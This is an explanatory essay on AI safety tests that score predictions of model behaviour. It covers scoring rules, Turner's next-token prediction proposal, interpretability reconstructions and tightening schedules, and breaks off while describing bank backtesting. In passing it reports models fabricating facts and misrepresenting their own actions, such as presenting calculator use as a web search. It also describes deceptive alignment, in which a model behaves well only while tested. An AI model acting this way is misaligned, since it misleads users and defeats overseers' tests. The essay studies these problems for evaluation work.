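# Tolerance and scope in safety tests that predict the behaviour of AI systems

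## What a prediction test measures

A prediction test is a safety test in which someone predicts what an AI system will do and a judge scores the prediction against the system's actual behaviour. Some researchers want developers to take these tests before they release a model, and want regulators to count the scores as evidence. Their reason is that a developer can try a model on some thousands of inputs, but the public will then try it on millions that nobody thought of. Chan (2024), in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, argues that a team that cannot predict the results of further tests probably cannot predict the model's behaviour in the world either, so its safety assurances deserve less credit.

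Most of these systems are language models. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Suppose the prompt is "The meeting has moved to" and, for simplicity, that only three continuations are possible. The model might give "Monday" a probability of 0.6, "Tuesday" 0.3 and "Friday" 0.1. These are its next-token probabilities. To write an answer, the program usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer ends. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore give different answers, and even a predictor with complete knowledge of the model could not always predict which one would appear.

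### The parts of a test

Chan describes a version of the test that a regulator might run. The developer gives the regulator a model and the results of the developer's own tests. The regulator writes new test items, of the same general kind but more varied, and describes them to the developer in detail. The developer makes a yes-or-no prediction of whether the model will succeed at each item. Someone then runs the items on the model, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions.

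The predictor here is a team of people, but it can also be a program. The test's other parts are the test items, the limits on what the predictor may know or do, the scoring rule that turns a prediction and an outcome into a number, and the pass mark.

The limits matter because the easiest way to predict a model is to run it. A developer who ran the test items in private and copied out the results would get a perfect score without showing any understanding of the model. Chan's regulator therefore puts the developer in a monitored environment without access to the model. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) faced the same problem in *ALMANACS*, which tests whether explanations of a language model help another program predict its answers. This is a standard test in research on explaining AI systems. It measures simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how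 well someone can predict a model's outputs with the help of an explanation. A copy of the model's internal numbers, offered as an explanation, would allow perfect prediction without helping anyone understand the model. Mills and colleagues therefore denied their predictor access to the model and showed it only past answers with explanations attached. They also avoided questions with objectively right answers, because a predictor that knows calculus can guess a competent model's calculus answers without knowing anything about that particular model.

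A stricter test requires the prediction before the model exists. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave their forecasting programs a description of an existing model, a look at a dataset for further training, and the definition of a fault such as deception or flattery. The programs had to estimate the probability that training the model on the dataset would make the fault significantly more common. The researchers held back the five strongest models and some of the datasets for the final scoring, so every test item combined a new model with a new dataset.

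Limits can also be too tight. Chan adds that people must still be able to predict a model's behaviour accurately when they understand the model well. Otherwise, a failed test gives no information about the developer.

### Scope and coverage

How demanding the test is depends on its tolerance and scope. Tolerance is the largest error the predictor can make and still pass. Scope is the range of inputs the test covers and the kind of output the predictor has to predict. In practice, testers set the scope first, because the kind of output determines the unit of error.

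A test's inputs may cover one narrow job, such as answering questions about chemistry, or sample everything that users type. There are more options for what to predict about the output. If a user asks a model to write a short program, a predictor might have to give the exact text of the reply, or the probabilities of each next token in it. A coarser prediction is whether the program will run correctly. A misbehaviour rate is coarser still, for example how many times in 100,000 replies the model will claim to have checked a program that it never ran. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes predictability as a research field, distinguishes predictions about a single input from predictions about a batch. A predictor can get a rate exactly right without identifying any of the conversations that will go wrong.

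Coverage is how much of what the system will meet and do in use is represented in the test. The designer sets the scope in writing, but coverage depends on how the system is used. A test of 10,000 exam questions from fifty subjects has a broad scope but may still cover little of what people ask a chatbot. Tests built from real conversations can also leave gaps. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed past ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI models to forecast how often each model would misbehave in use. Their main forecasts excluded business customers on the Enterprise plan, software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files, so those forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic. A test also needs to cover the system's behaviour. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and ran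 a separate search for new kinds, which a fixed list could not include.

### Three scoring rules

For next-token probabilities the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible token, take the actual probability and multiply it by the natural logarithm of the actual probability divided by the predicted one; then add up the results. Say that someone predicts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for Monday, Tuesday and Friday, where the model's own figures are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

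0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.109 + 0 − 0.069 = 0.040

The score is measured in nats and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree completely. It heavily penalises a predictor who gives a very low probability to something the model does fairly often. If a predictor gives Monday 0.65, Tuesday 0.349 and Friday 0.001, the Monday probability is closer than before, but the error rises to about 0.37 nats, nine times as much. Mills and colleagues, who used the measure on a model's probability of answering "yes", note that it is a proper scoring rule, which means that predictors get the best expected score by stating what they actually believe.

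The Brier score, which is also proper, applies to yes/no outcomes. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a predictor gives a model chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 of solving four tasks, and the model solves the first two and fails the others. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, so the Brier score is 0.125. Lower scores are better, and a predictor who says 0.5 every time always scores 0.25.

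Even a perfect predictor may be unable to achieve a Brier score of zero. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of an event that happens 70% of the time. The best possible forecast is 0.7, and its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If a designer sets a pass mark of 0.1 for such events, no amount of understanding will be enough to meet it. A perfect predictor can score zero on the Kullback–Leibler measure when the judge can read the model's probabilities directly, because the forecast is then compared with those probabilities rather than with a chance outcome.

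Misbehaviour is so rare that nearly every forecast of its rate looks excellent in absolute terms, so rates need a different measure. Multiplicative error is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller. In an example from OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5, written 1.5x. Absolute and multiplicative error can rank the same mistakes differently. For the model GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 127.2 cases of fabricated facts per 100,000 replies and later measured 322.3. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search, they forecast 1.7 and measured 35.2. The error for fabricated facts is much larger in absolute terms, at 195 cases against 33, but smaller in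 multiplicative terms, at 2.5x against 21x. Williams and colleagues prefer multiplicative error because they care about whether a forecast materially changes how much of a given harm to expect.

Multiplicative error doesn't work when one of the rates is zero, so the researchers added half a case to every count and one to every total. No cases in 100,000 replies then becomes a rate of about 0.5 per 100,000. Multiplicative error is also poorly suited to statistical testing, so for formal comparisons they used a proper scoring rule that measures how surprising the observed counts would be if the forecast were true.

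### Choices within tolerance

A scoring rule gives one error for each item, and the designer must choose how to combine them. In a test of 200 prompts, a predictor might have an error of 0.01 nats on 199 of them, which is about the error from predicting 57% for an event with a true probability of 50%. On the last prompt its error might be 3.0 nats, the error from giving 5% to a token that the model is certain to produce. The average is (199 × 0.01 + 3.0) / 200, or about 0.025 nats. The predictor passes if a tolerance of 0.05 nats applies to the average, but if the same tolerance applies to the worst case, its error is 60 times the limit. If the last prompt is the one where the model starts giving instructions for a poison, a test based on the average passes a predictor that failed to predict the only behaviour that mattered.

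A median can hide large errors. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5x for its forecasts, but the worst errors were roughly ten times larger, and the forecast for calculator hacking was off by 21x. Worst-case scoring doesn't hide such errors, but it makes a large test harder to pass than a small one at the same tolerance, because each added item is another chance to fail. It also covers only the items someone tried. Intermediate options include weighted averages, which count dangerous topics more heavily, and rules that allow a small fixed share of large errors.

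A tolerance can be two-sided, penalising forecasts that are too high or too low, or one-sided, penalising only errors in the dangerous direction. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would conceal its uncertainty in 339 cases per 100,000, and measured 246.8. This 1.37x error fails a two-sided tolerance of 1.3x but passes a one-sided one, because the model did better than forecast. Chan sees a case for asymmetry, since underestimating a model's capabilities may lead to the release of something harmful, but he warns that developers penalised only for underestimates will learn to overestimate everything. He suggests also grading the reasoning behind the predictions, or looking for overestimates that recur across tests.

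Finally, a tolerance can be absolute or relative to a baseline. Absolute figures can easily mislead. If a model solves 95% of its tasks, a predictor who says 0.95 every time has a Brier score of 0.0475 without being able to tell which tasks will fail. The results of Chen and colleagues show a milder form of this effect. Their best forecaster scored 0.134, which looks like a large gain on the 0.25 of a constant 0.5. But the fault became more common in only about 22% of their test items, and a constant forecast of 0.22 would have scored about 0.17. The forecaster still beat that baseline, but by less than the first comparison suggests. For this reason, *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for programs that predict whether a model will answer correctly, includes a rescaled Brier score on which a perfect predictor gets 1 and a predictor who always states the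 model's average success rate gets 0. Chan's baseline is a human control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size, and that the developer has to beat.

### Predictable and safe

Accurate predictions do not by themselves show that a system is safe, whatever tolerance and scope the test uses. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a system that always produces the worst possible outcome. A predictor who says "the worst" every time is never wrong, so the system counts as perfectly predictable. Pacchiardi and colleagues faced a similar problem when they designed their benchmark, because ranking models on predictability alone would have put a model that failed every task at the top. In the discussion of Turner's *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* (2023), a reader objected that, taken literally, the proposed test would let developers release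 a model that they could reliably predict would cause harm. Turner agreed that the test was meant to establish that a model is predictable, not that it is safe.

A prediction test needs a judgement of whether the predicted behaviour is acceptable, as well as whether the prediction is accurate. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* sets a separate threshold for each. It looks for the largest set of conditions in which the system's expected quality is at least ω and the prediction error is at most σ. The tolerance is σ. The predictor's skill has no bearing on ω, which someone has to choose, because even a perfectly accurate forecast of 35 cases per 100,000 does not settle whether 35 is too many.

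Predictability is still valuable in itself, because people can work around faults they expect. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two self-driving systems. One detects pedestrians reliably by day but often misses them at night. The other performs better overall but fails at random. They judge the first to be safer because a human can take over driving at night, but it is safer only if someone actually does so.

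The main proposals differ in tolerance and scope. Turner's, which he stopped endorsing in 2024, requires developers to predict next-token probabilities within a fixed error. A variant starts with a loose tolerance and tightens it over time. Chan's prediction evaluations concern the results of whole tasks, as do programs that estimate a model's chance of success on each input. Williams and colleagues' deployment simulation forecasts how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur. One objection to all of these proposals is that accurate prediction would not show a model to be safe, whatever the tolerance or scope.

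## Predicting every next-token probability within a fixed error

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed the strictest of these tests in June 2023. His post *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* imagines a developer who claims to know a model's goals and that it is safe. To check the claim, someone gives the developer a random prompt, such as "In the year 2042, humans finally". The developer predicts that the most likely next token is "unlocked", with a probability of 0.04, then "achieved", with 0.015, and continues down the list. Turner thought that roughly correct predictions on hundreds of varied prompts would be strong evidence that the developer understood the model.

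### The rules

Under Turner's proposal, the government writes new prompts for each attempt. The developers have to predict the next-token probabilities without running the model. They may use another AI system only if they can pass the same test on that system. Without this rule, they could train a similar model and copy its probabilities.

A reader pointed out a gap in the helper rule. A language model is largely a long chain of simple operations, such as multiplying a list of numbers by a fixed table of other numbers. Anyone who has memorised the table can predict the result of that operation. If this makes each operation an approved helper, the developers can link the helpers together and rebuild the model they are not allowed to run. This did not worry Turner, but elsewhere in the discussion he suggested a stricter wording that would close the gap by requiring developers to predict the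 output of the combined system as well as the outputs of its parts.

Turner allows the predicted log-probabilities to be wrong by up to a fixed amount, averaged over the prompts. Logarithms make the error depend on ratios, so predicting 0.02 for a token whose true probability is 0.04 is as large an error as predicting 0.2 when the true probability is 0.4. The average can give more weight to important prompts. Turner's example is prompts that try to turn the model into an agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.

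A model can also be dangerous before its release. Turner therefore imagined combining the test with licences, limits on computing power and other safety tests. Developers might also have to pass the test at regular checkpoints during training to continue.

### Turner's reasons

Turner expected that developers would have to understand a model to predict every next-token probability within a fixed error. He thought the statistics of the training text would help, but that below a certain error developers would need to know how the model arrives at its probabilities. He presented this as an intuition, and mainly expected it to fail if the tolerance was too loose or the prompts were not diverse enough.

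The test would also change developers' incentives. A company now faces no penalty when its new model is harder to predict than the last one. Under Turner's test, such a model would have more trouble getting approval, so its benefits would have to outweigh that added difficulty. Profit-seeking companies would fund research on predicting and interpreting models, which Turner saw as progress on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

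A model could be made more predictable without anyone learning anything. One reader suggested training the model to follow word-pair frequencies more closely and then "predicting" it from a table of those frequencies. Turner replied that this would badly damage the model's performance. That is plausible if the tolerance is tight, because a model that mostly followed word pairs would write nonsense. If the tolerance is loose, a small amount of this training might be enough to bring the predictions within it.

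Turner also considered developers who ask for quick approval because they have only slightly fine-tuned a model, that is, trained an existing model a little further. He argued that if they made only a few changes and understand them, they should still be able to predict the model well enough to pass. The regulator would not have to commit to a theory of which tests will reveal which abilities, or of how long alignment research will take.

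Turner anticipated the question of why anyone would want a model they could simulate by hand. He answered that developers would painstakingly predict a few hundred forward passes to get permission to run millions. A forward pass is one run through the network and produces one set of next-token probabilities. The predictions would only have to be approximately right, and the prompts would not test the huge number of facts the model had memorised.

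His answer assumes that a shortcut exists. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter (a number adjusted during training). At one operation per second, a person would need almost five months to process a single token with a 6.3-million-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards. That person would also, in effect, be running the model, which is against the rules. Developers could pass only by finding a much shorter description of what the network does.

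### One prompt, scored in several ways

Turner gives no formula for the error. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a natural choice, because it too works with log-probabilities. Suppose that the developer predicts 0.04 for "unlocked" and 0.015 for "achieved", and that the model's actual figures are 0.06 and 0.015. All other tokens together then have 0.945 in the prediction and 0.925 in the model. If the judge treats them as a single outcome, the error is:

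0.06 × ln(0.06/0.04) + 0.015 × ln(0.015/0.015) + 0.925 × ln(0.925/0.945) = 0.0243 + 0 − 0.0198 = 0.0045 nats

This is a form of top-k scoring, which Turner mentions as an option, with k = 2. The model will write one of these two tokens in only 7.5% of runs. The judge has not checked what the developer expects in the other 92.5%, even though the result looks almost perfect.

A judge who scores every token also has to check how the developer spread the remaining probability. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the model divides its remaining 0.925 equally among 500 plausible ones. A developer who doesn't know which 500 might give all the remaining tokens equal probability, so each plausible one would get about a hundredth of its correct share. This adds 0.925 × ln(100), or about 4.26 nats, to the error.

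| Tokens scored | Vocabulary | What the developer knows about the other tokens | Error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top two | Any size | Nothing | 0.0045 |
| All | 50,000 | A list of 1,000 that includes the right 500 | 0.65 |
| All | 5,000 | Nothing | 2.13 |
| All | 50,000 | Nothing | 4.26 |

Cutting the vocabulary to 5,000 halves the error, although the developer knows no more than before. Turner noticed that his test would therefore favour models with small vocabularies. Part of the gain is illusory, because a small vocabulary contains fewer whole words and the model has to build more of them from fragments. Some choices it would have made at the first token move to later tokens, which a test of the first token does not cover.

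Researchers already use top-k scoring to compare models. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a study of how language models store and retrieve notes, measures the divergence between two models over the 100 highest-scoring tokens. The share of probability that a cut-off leaves out depends on the prompt. After "The capital of France is", the top two tokens may cover nearly all of the probability, but after an open-ended prompt the top two cover very little. Top-k scoring is therefore most lenient on prompts where the model's behaviour varies most.

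The measured error also depends on the formula. Suppose the judge averages the differences in log-probability for the top two tokens, without weighting them by how likely the tokens are. The difference is 0.41 for "unlocked" and zero for "achieved", so the average is 0.20. This is about 45 times the error under the Kullback–Leibler measure for the same prediction, so a regulator that sets a tolerance of 0.05 also needs to specify the formula.

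The weights given to prompts can change whether a developer passes. Suppose a test has 190 ordinary prompts, on which the developer's error is 0.03 nats, and ten prompts designed to turn the model into an agent, on which the error is 0.40 nats. The unweighted average is 0.0485, so the developer passes at a tolerance of 0.05. If each agent prompt counts ten times, the average rises to (190 × 0.03 + 100 × 0.40) / 290, or about 0.158, and the developer fails.

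### How closely readable reconstructions match a model

Turner thought developers probably could not pass the test even for solu-2l, a research model with two layers and 6.3 million parameters, without serious effort and a solution to superposition. Superposition means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron helps represent many unrelated concepts. He was not sure that developers could pass the test even with a deep qualitative understanding of a model.

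The closest thing to a measurement comes from researchers who build readable reconstructions of networks and check how well these reproduce the original's outputs. Most language models consist mainly of attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs with a "cross-layer transcoder", a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later MLP. People can label many of the features. One promotes answers that end in 5 when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

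The Anthropic researchers' largest reconstruction of an 18-layer model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active on an average token. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. The researchers had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the match may well be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. On the other hand, they reconstructed only the MLPs and let the attention layers run as usual. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still gives a figure of about 50% for reconstructions of this kind.

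Ameisen and colleagues also describe a version that matches the original exactly. For a given prompt, they copy the attention patterns from the original model's own run and add a correction for everything the features failed to reproduce. This version is useful for studying an answer the model has already given, but developers could not use it in Turner's test because calculating the corrections requires running the model.

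Since 2025 researchers have improved the training of these reconstructions. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the MLPs of Qwen3-8B-Base, which has about 8 billion parameters. The standard method left 32% of the variation in the MLPs' outputs unexplained, and their method left 27% while using fewer active features. The middle layers were the hardest to reconstruct. When every layer had the same number of active features, more than 40% of the variation was unexplained in layers 15 to 19.

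Figures like these describe the inside of the network and do not convert into an error on its outputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured both internal and output error for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They compared transcoders with a method that kept only the few dozen most active neurons in each layer, switched off the rest, and trained a simple correction to the result. Transcoders reproduced the MLPs' outputs better, but the corrected neurons came closer to the original model's next-token probabilities. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect behaviour. The comparison favours the neurons somewhat, because the correction's training directly penalised divergence from the original model's probabilities. It still shows that a developer could explain more of a network's internal activity without getting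 any better at Turner's task.

Researchers have reported much higher match rates on narrow tasks. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a reconstruction of a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the original's top token 98.7% of the time. The prompts came from three steps of a memory program, and the researchers measured the token that follows a fixed opening in a structured format, where there may be few sensible ways to continue. Turner wanted diverse prompts for this reason, so the 98.7% is weak evidence of how the same reconstruction would do on his test.

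A match rate puts only a lower limit on the log-probability error. Say that the original gives its top token a probability of 0.7 and the runner-up 0.1. A reconstruction that puts the runner-up first must give it at least as much probability as the top token, and the smallest error comes from giving both 0.4:

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.392 − 0.139 = 0.253 nats

If half of the prompts go wrong in this way and the other half are perfect, the average error is about 0.127 nats, two and a half times a tolerance of 0.05. The error can be smaller when the original's top two probabilities are closer together. If they are 0.6 and 0.3, the smallest error for a mismatch is 0.051 and the average is 0.025, which would pass. These averages are best cases because they assume that the reconstruction makes no other mistakes. A reconstruction with a 50% match could therefore meet a tolerance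 of 0.05 only if most of its mismatches were on prompts where the original's top two probabilities were close, and it had nearly everything else right.

Even the 50% figure overstates what developers can predict, because a computer produced those matches by running a program with millions of features. Turner's helper rule would forbid developers to use that program unless they could predict its outputs too. The program also contained the original model's attention layers. Nobody in these studies predicted the probabilities for a new prompt from a description of the features.

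Researchers have made some progress on explaining whole networks, including attention. Goodfire, an interpretability company, split the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into simpler pieces. That model is about ten times the size of the one Turner thought was probably out of reach. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which presents the method, notes that earlier work of this kind dealt mainly with toy models or parts of larger models. To pass Turner's test, developers would still have to work out what the pieces do together on a prompt they have never seen.

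The evidence on fine-tuning is more encouraging for Turner's proposal. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) compared a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters to a version that another developer had fine-tuned to reason at length. The two models' most likely next tokens differed at 39.2% of positions in text that the fine-tuned version had written. A developer who had passed the test on the first model would therefore have learned much less about the second than one might expect for a fine-tuned version, which supports Turner's refusal to approve fine-tuned models without a new test.

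Hu and colleagues then put the original MLPs into the fine-tuned model and trained a small, readable add-on to supply the difference. The add-on reduced the share of positions where the hybrid disagreed with the fine-tuned model from 28.5% to between 13.6% and 9.2%, depending on how many features were active. The change was far easier to describe than the whole network, as Turner would have hoped. A language model classified only 8.6% of a sample of the add-on's features as specific to reasoning, 37% as concerning technical content, and about 48% as features of any language model. A developer who believed that the extra training had only taught the model to reason would have missed most of what the add-on had to supply.

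### The objection that the test is a ban

Several readers told Turner that he had in effect proposed a ban. One asked whether anybody could pass the test even for an obviously harmless model, such as a new fine-tune of Llama 7B, a small model from Meta. If not, the reader said, Turner should argue openly for a ban instead of inventing an impossible standard. This reader appealed to computational irreducibility, the idea that some processes have no shortcut, so carrying out every step is the fastest way to learn the result. Another reader thought the rule would outlaw programs that recognise handwritten digits, and compared it to the United States banning nuclear weapons research in 1943 while its rivals carried on.

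Turner anticipated much of this. In his post, he answered "Good" to the remark that no one would be able to train new frontier models for a long time. But he shared the worry that the delay might be too long, so he was not lobbying for the test as it stood. When the objection came up again in the comments, he replied that he wanted to explore the test's advantages and drawbacks and find milder versions that kept most of the advantages. In the post, he mentioned starting with a looser error limit. He also mentioned requiring a prediction only of the algorithm that a model will write in a coding task, which he thought was "way too easy".

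Parts of the objection are weaker than they look. Irreducibility would rule out an exact shortcut, but Turner allows for error, and experiments would have to settle whether an approximate shortcut exists. His title limits the proposal to powerful models, which presumably excludes digit recognisers, although he never says how powerful a model must be to count. The main charge still stands, because the reconstructions of 2025 and 2026 do not come close to showing that a developer could pass the test with a frontier model at a tight tolerance. A government that adopted the test now would therefore block such models until that changed.

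Turner did see a difference between his test and a simple ban, such as a 30-year limit on the computing power that developers may use for training. He argued that nobody has a good reason to choose 30 years, whereas his test would give governments a criterion for letting development resume. Companies would also have a reason to work towards meeting it, since each advance in predicting models would bring approval closer. Another reader doubted that any official would hold back a major industry for a test with no clear link to citizens' safety, and preferred to have independent teams try to make the model do something dangerous. Turner agreed that governments should do that as well.

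### What Turner took back

The comparison with a 30-year limit works only if passing the test is enough to justify release, and Turner soon stopped believing this. He had first presented the test as a sufficient condition for deploying powerful language models, but he withdrew that claim on 26 June 2023 after an exchange with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. He now thought that governments should probably ban powerful models indefinitely and should strongly consider the prediction test as one tool among others. He also disowned his answer about the 30-year limit, though he felt that it still pointed to real benefits. Readers had accused him of wanting a ban, and this was now largely true, but he no longer relied on the test to bring one about.

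On 26 March 2024 he added a note to the post saying that he no longer endorsed the proposal, because he had realised that he did not believe in deceptive alignment. This is a hypothetical failure of training in which a model ends up with a goal that its developers did not intend, and behaves well during training and testing only because doing so helps it to reach that goal later. Once it can pursue the goal safely, its behaviour changes. Three weeks earlier, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) had criticised the reasoning behind several predictions of catastrophe and described some of the technical arguments for deceptive alignment as unfounded. He also regretted the thousands of hours he had spent proving theorems about power-seeking. He remained worried about other dangers, including people turning AI systems into agents.

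The note does not explain why doubts about deceptive alignment count against the test, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. If a model might behave well in every test and badly afterwards, good test results are weak evidence, and a regulator has reason to demand that developers know how the model works. If such deception is very unlikely, ordinary tests of behaviour deserve more trust, and the effort of predicting every token is harder to justify. Turner's arguments about incentives and fine-tuned models do not depend on deceptive alignment, so his change of mind does not affect them.

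## Starting with a loose tolerance and tightening it

In *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, Turner suggested that the regulator could make his test less like a ban by accepting more misprediction at first and lowering the limit over time. He wrote that the relaxed test should be easier to pass but should still require developers to understand the model deeply. He gave no figures, timetable or rule for deciding when to lower the limit.

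It is hard to do both. Turner expected developers to need that understanding only below a certain level of error, and nobody has measured that level. Suppose it is 1 nat, and a regulator starts with a limit of 3.2 nats and halves it every year, reaching 0.05 nats after six years. In the first two years, when the limits are 3.2 and 1.6 nats, a predictor who knew a lot about ordinary text and nothing about the model could pass. The regulator would not know this, because it would not know the level.

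### What triggers a step

The simplest trigger for tightening is a date set in advance. Companies then know years ahead what they will have to achieve and can plan their research around it. But whoever sets the dates can postpone them, and companies that expect to fail the next step will ask for a delay. In March 2020 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, postponed its revised rules on trading risk, moving the start date of its chapter on backtesting, *Internal models approach*, from January 2022 to January 2023.

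Developers can move dates even more easily when they set their own. Anthropic publishes safety goals with target dates, and archives those it has completed or "meaningfully modified" in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The dates do not always slip, and the company reports that it completed one goal, an automated method for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early. In November 2026 Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, its chief executive recommended 60 to 90 days and said that the company might lengthen its own wait over time. The wait is a safety limit that starts loose, although it is not a prediction test. It has no date for the next step, and Anthropic, which has to obey the limit, decides when to tighten it.

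If models become harder to predict faster than predictors improve, a schedule that tightens the limit on fixed dates will eventually block new models. Suppose research reduces the error on any given model by 30% a year, but the same methods produce 60% more error on each year's new model than on the previous year's. The developer's error then grows by 12% a year, since 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12. A developer who starts with an error of 0.8 nats is well under a limit of 3.2. A year later, the error is 0.90 and the limit is 1.6. The year after that, the error is 1.00 and the limit is 0.8, so the developer fails. The regulator must then either block new models or abandon the schedule.

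Hubinger (2023), in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, proposed that developers should have to show more understanding of their models as the models become more capable. He was discussing tests of understanding in general, and doubted that prediction was a good one. If we applied his idea to a tolerance, the developer of a model that can only summarise documents might have to predict its behaviour to within 1 nat, while the developer of a model that can break into computer networks might have to predict it to within 0.05 nats.

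For this to work, regulators would need to measure capability reliably. Hubinger thinks capabilities are harder to fake than good intentions. A deceptive model could easily act as if it shared its developers' aims. It would have more trouble hiding an ability if the developers trained it directly on a task that required the ability, because the training would reinforce success. Developers could still delay a step by trying only weakly to bring out the model's abilities, so an outsider should run or check these tests. A regulator could also delay a step by raising the capability threshold.

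If capability grows faster than developers' ability to predict how models behave, this schedule blocks the most capable models and leaves weaker ones on the market, whereas a dated schedule would tighten the limit for harmless models too. But it is hard to decide which tolerance each level of capability requires. Hubinger notes that there may not yet be any model that people understand well enough to catch its dangerous failures, so a regulator may have nothing to base the figure on. In the comments on his post, Turner mentioned a related arrangement in which developers would get permission to train larger models only after they had predicted the behaviour of the previous batch, however long that took.

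A regulator could also set the pass mark at the score of a control group, like Chan's, of people who know only basic facts about the model. A developer who predicts worse than this group probably does not understand the model well. Chan does not present this as a tightening schedule, but the mark would rise without a new decision whenever general knowledge about AI models improved. Suppose the control group correctly predicts 65% of a model's yes-or-no test results and the developer passes with 72%. If published research raises the group's accuracy to 75% on the next model, a developer who still gets 72% fails.

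There is no date to postpone, but whoever chooses the group could still delay the tightening by choosing weak forecasters. Developers could do the same by publishing less about how their models behave. The more serious problem is that the pass mark falls as models become harder to predict, so it would be lowest when people understood the models least. If the group's accuracy fell to 52%, a developer could pass with 55%, which is barely better than tossing a coin. Chan also warns that accuracy may vary too little between predictors for the comparison to be worth making, in which case beating the control group could be mostly luck.

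A control group would be more useful for finding the loosest tolerance worth setting. If people who know only basic facts can predict a model within 1 nat, any limit above 1 nat doesn't test the developer's understanding. Turner's proposal has no starting point based on a control group, but a regulator could set the first limit below the group's error and use the model's capability to decide how much further to tighten it.

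### For and against a loose start

The best argument for starting loose is that a limit nobody can meet gives developers little reason to improve. A company that spent heavily on research and cut its error from 3 nats to 0.5 would still be denied approval under a fixed limit of 0.05 nats, just like a company that did nothing. Under the halving schedule, it would pass the limits of 1.6 and 0.8. An impossible limit also gives every developer a reason to campaign for repeal, whereas companies that can pass have a reason to defend a rule that holds back their less careful rivals.

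Early rounds would also show how tight a tolerance developers can meet. Chan points out that accurate predictions may be difficult even after developers have tried extensively to understand a model. He suggests that they experiment with prediction tests internally, where they can vary the time, information and computing power available without a release depending on the result.

The best argument against a loose start is that it lets companies release models that nobody understands. Turner had the same worry about a high tolerance. He accepted that many different algorithms could produce nearly the same probabilities, so even 200 successful predictions might not show which one the model uses. A looser tolerance leaves more algorithms possible. Tightening it later would not affect models already approved unless approvals expired, and a company that has published a model's parameters cannot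 recall the copies.

Hubinger worries that society could settle on a weak standard. If meeting it became synonymous with safety, it could become almost impossible to get developers to do more. His concern is about audits that look only at a model's behaviour, but a loose tolerance that companies already meet could have the same effect.

Tightening the limit on average error may also fail to catch the worst errors. The predictor who failed badly only on the poison prompt had an average error of 0.025 nats, and would still pass if the regulator cut the limit from 0.05 to 0.03. Hubinger argues that tests of understanding should rest on worst-case guarantees, because good average results on a narrow set of inputs may not help with the worst failures in the real world. One of Turner's readers expected that developers who almost pass might tune their model to be more predictable on test-like prompts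 but not on unfamiliar ones. Each cut to the limit would put some developers in that position.

Some of these dangers shrink if passing an early step earns limited permission or failing it has limited consequences. Chan would let the regulator match its response to the possible harm, from requesting more tests to blocking the model's release. Hubinger suggests that, if AI advances slowly enough, developers might at first only have to explain each failure after it occurs, but he adds that at some point a failure could be unrecoverable. Bank regulators have used such graded consequences since the 1990s.

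### How regulators test banks' risk models

Banks have to hold capital, which is money from shareholders and past profits that can absorb losses. Many calculate part of the requirement with their own models of trading risk. A bank whose model underestimates its losses can hold less capital, so regulators need a way to check the model. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out such a check, and banks that used their own models had to start using it by the end of 1997.

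Each day the model estimates the bank's 99% value at risk, the loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. If this figure is $50 million and the bank loses $60 million the next day, supervisors record an exception. They count exceptions over the last 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average in that period.

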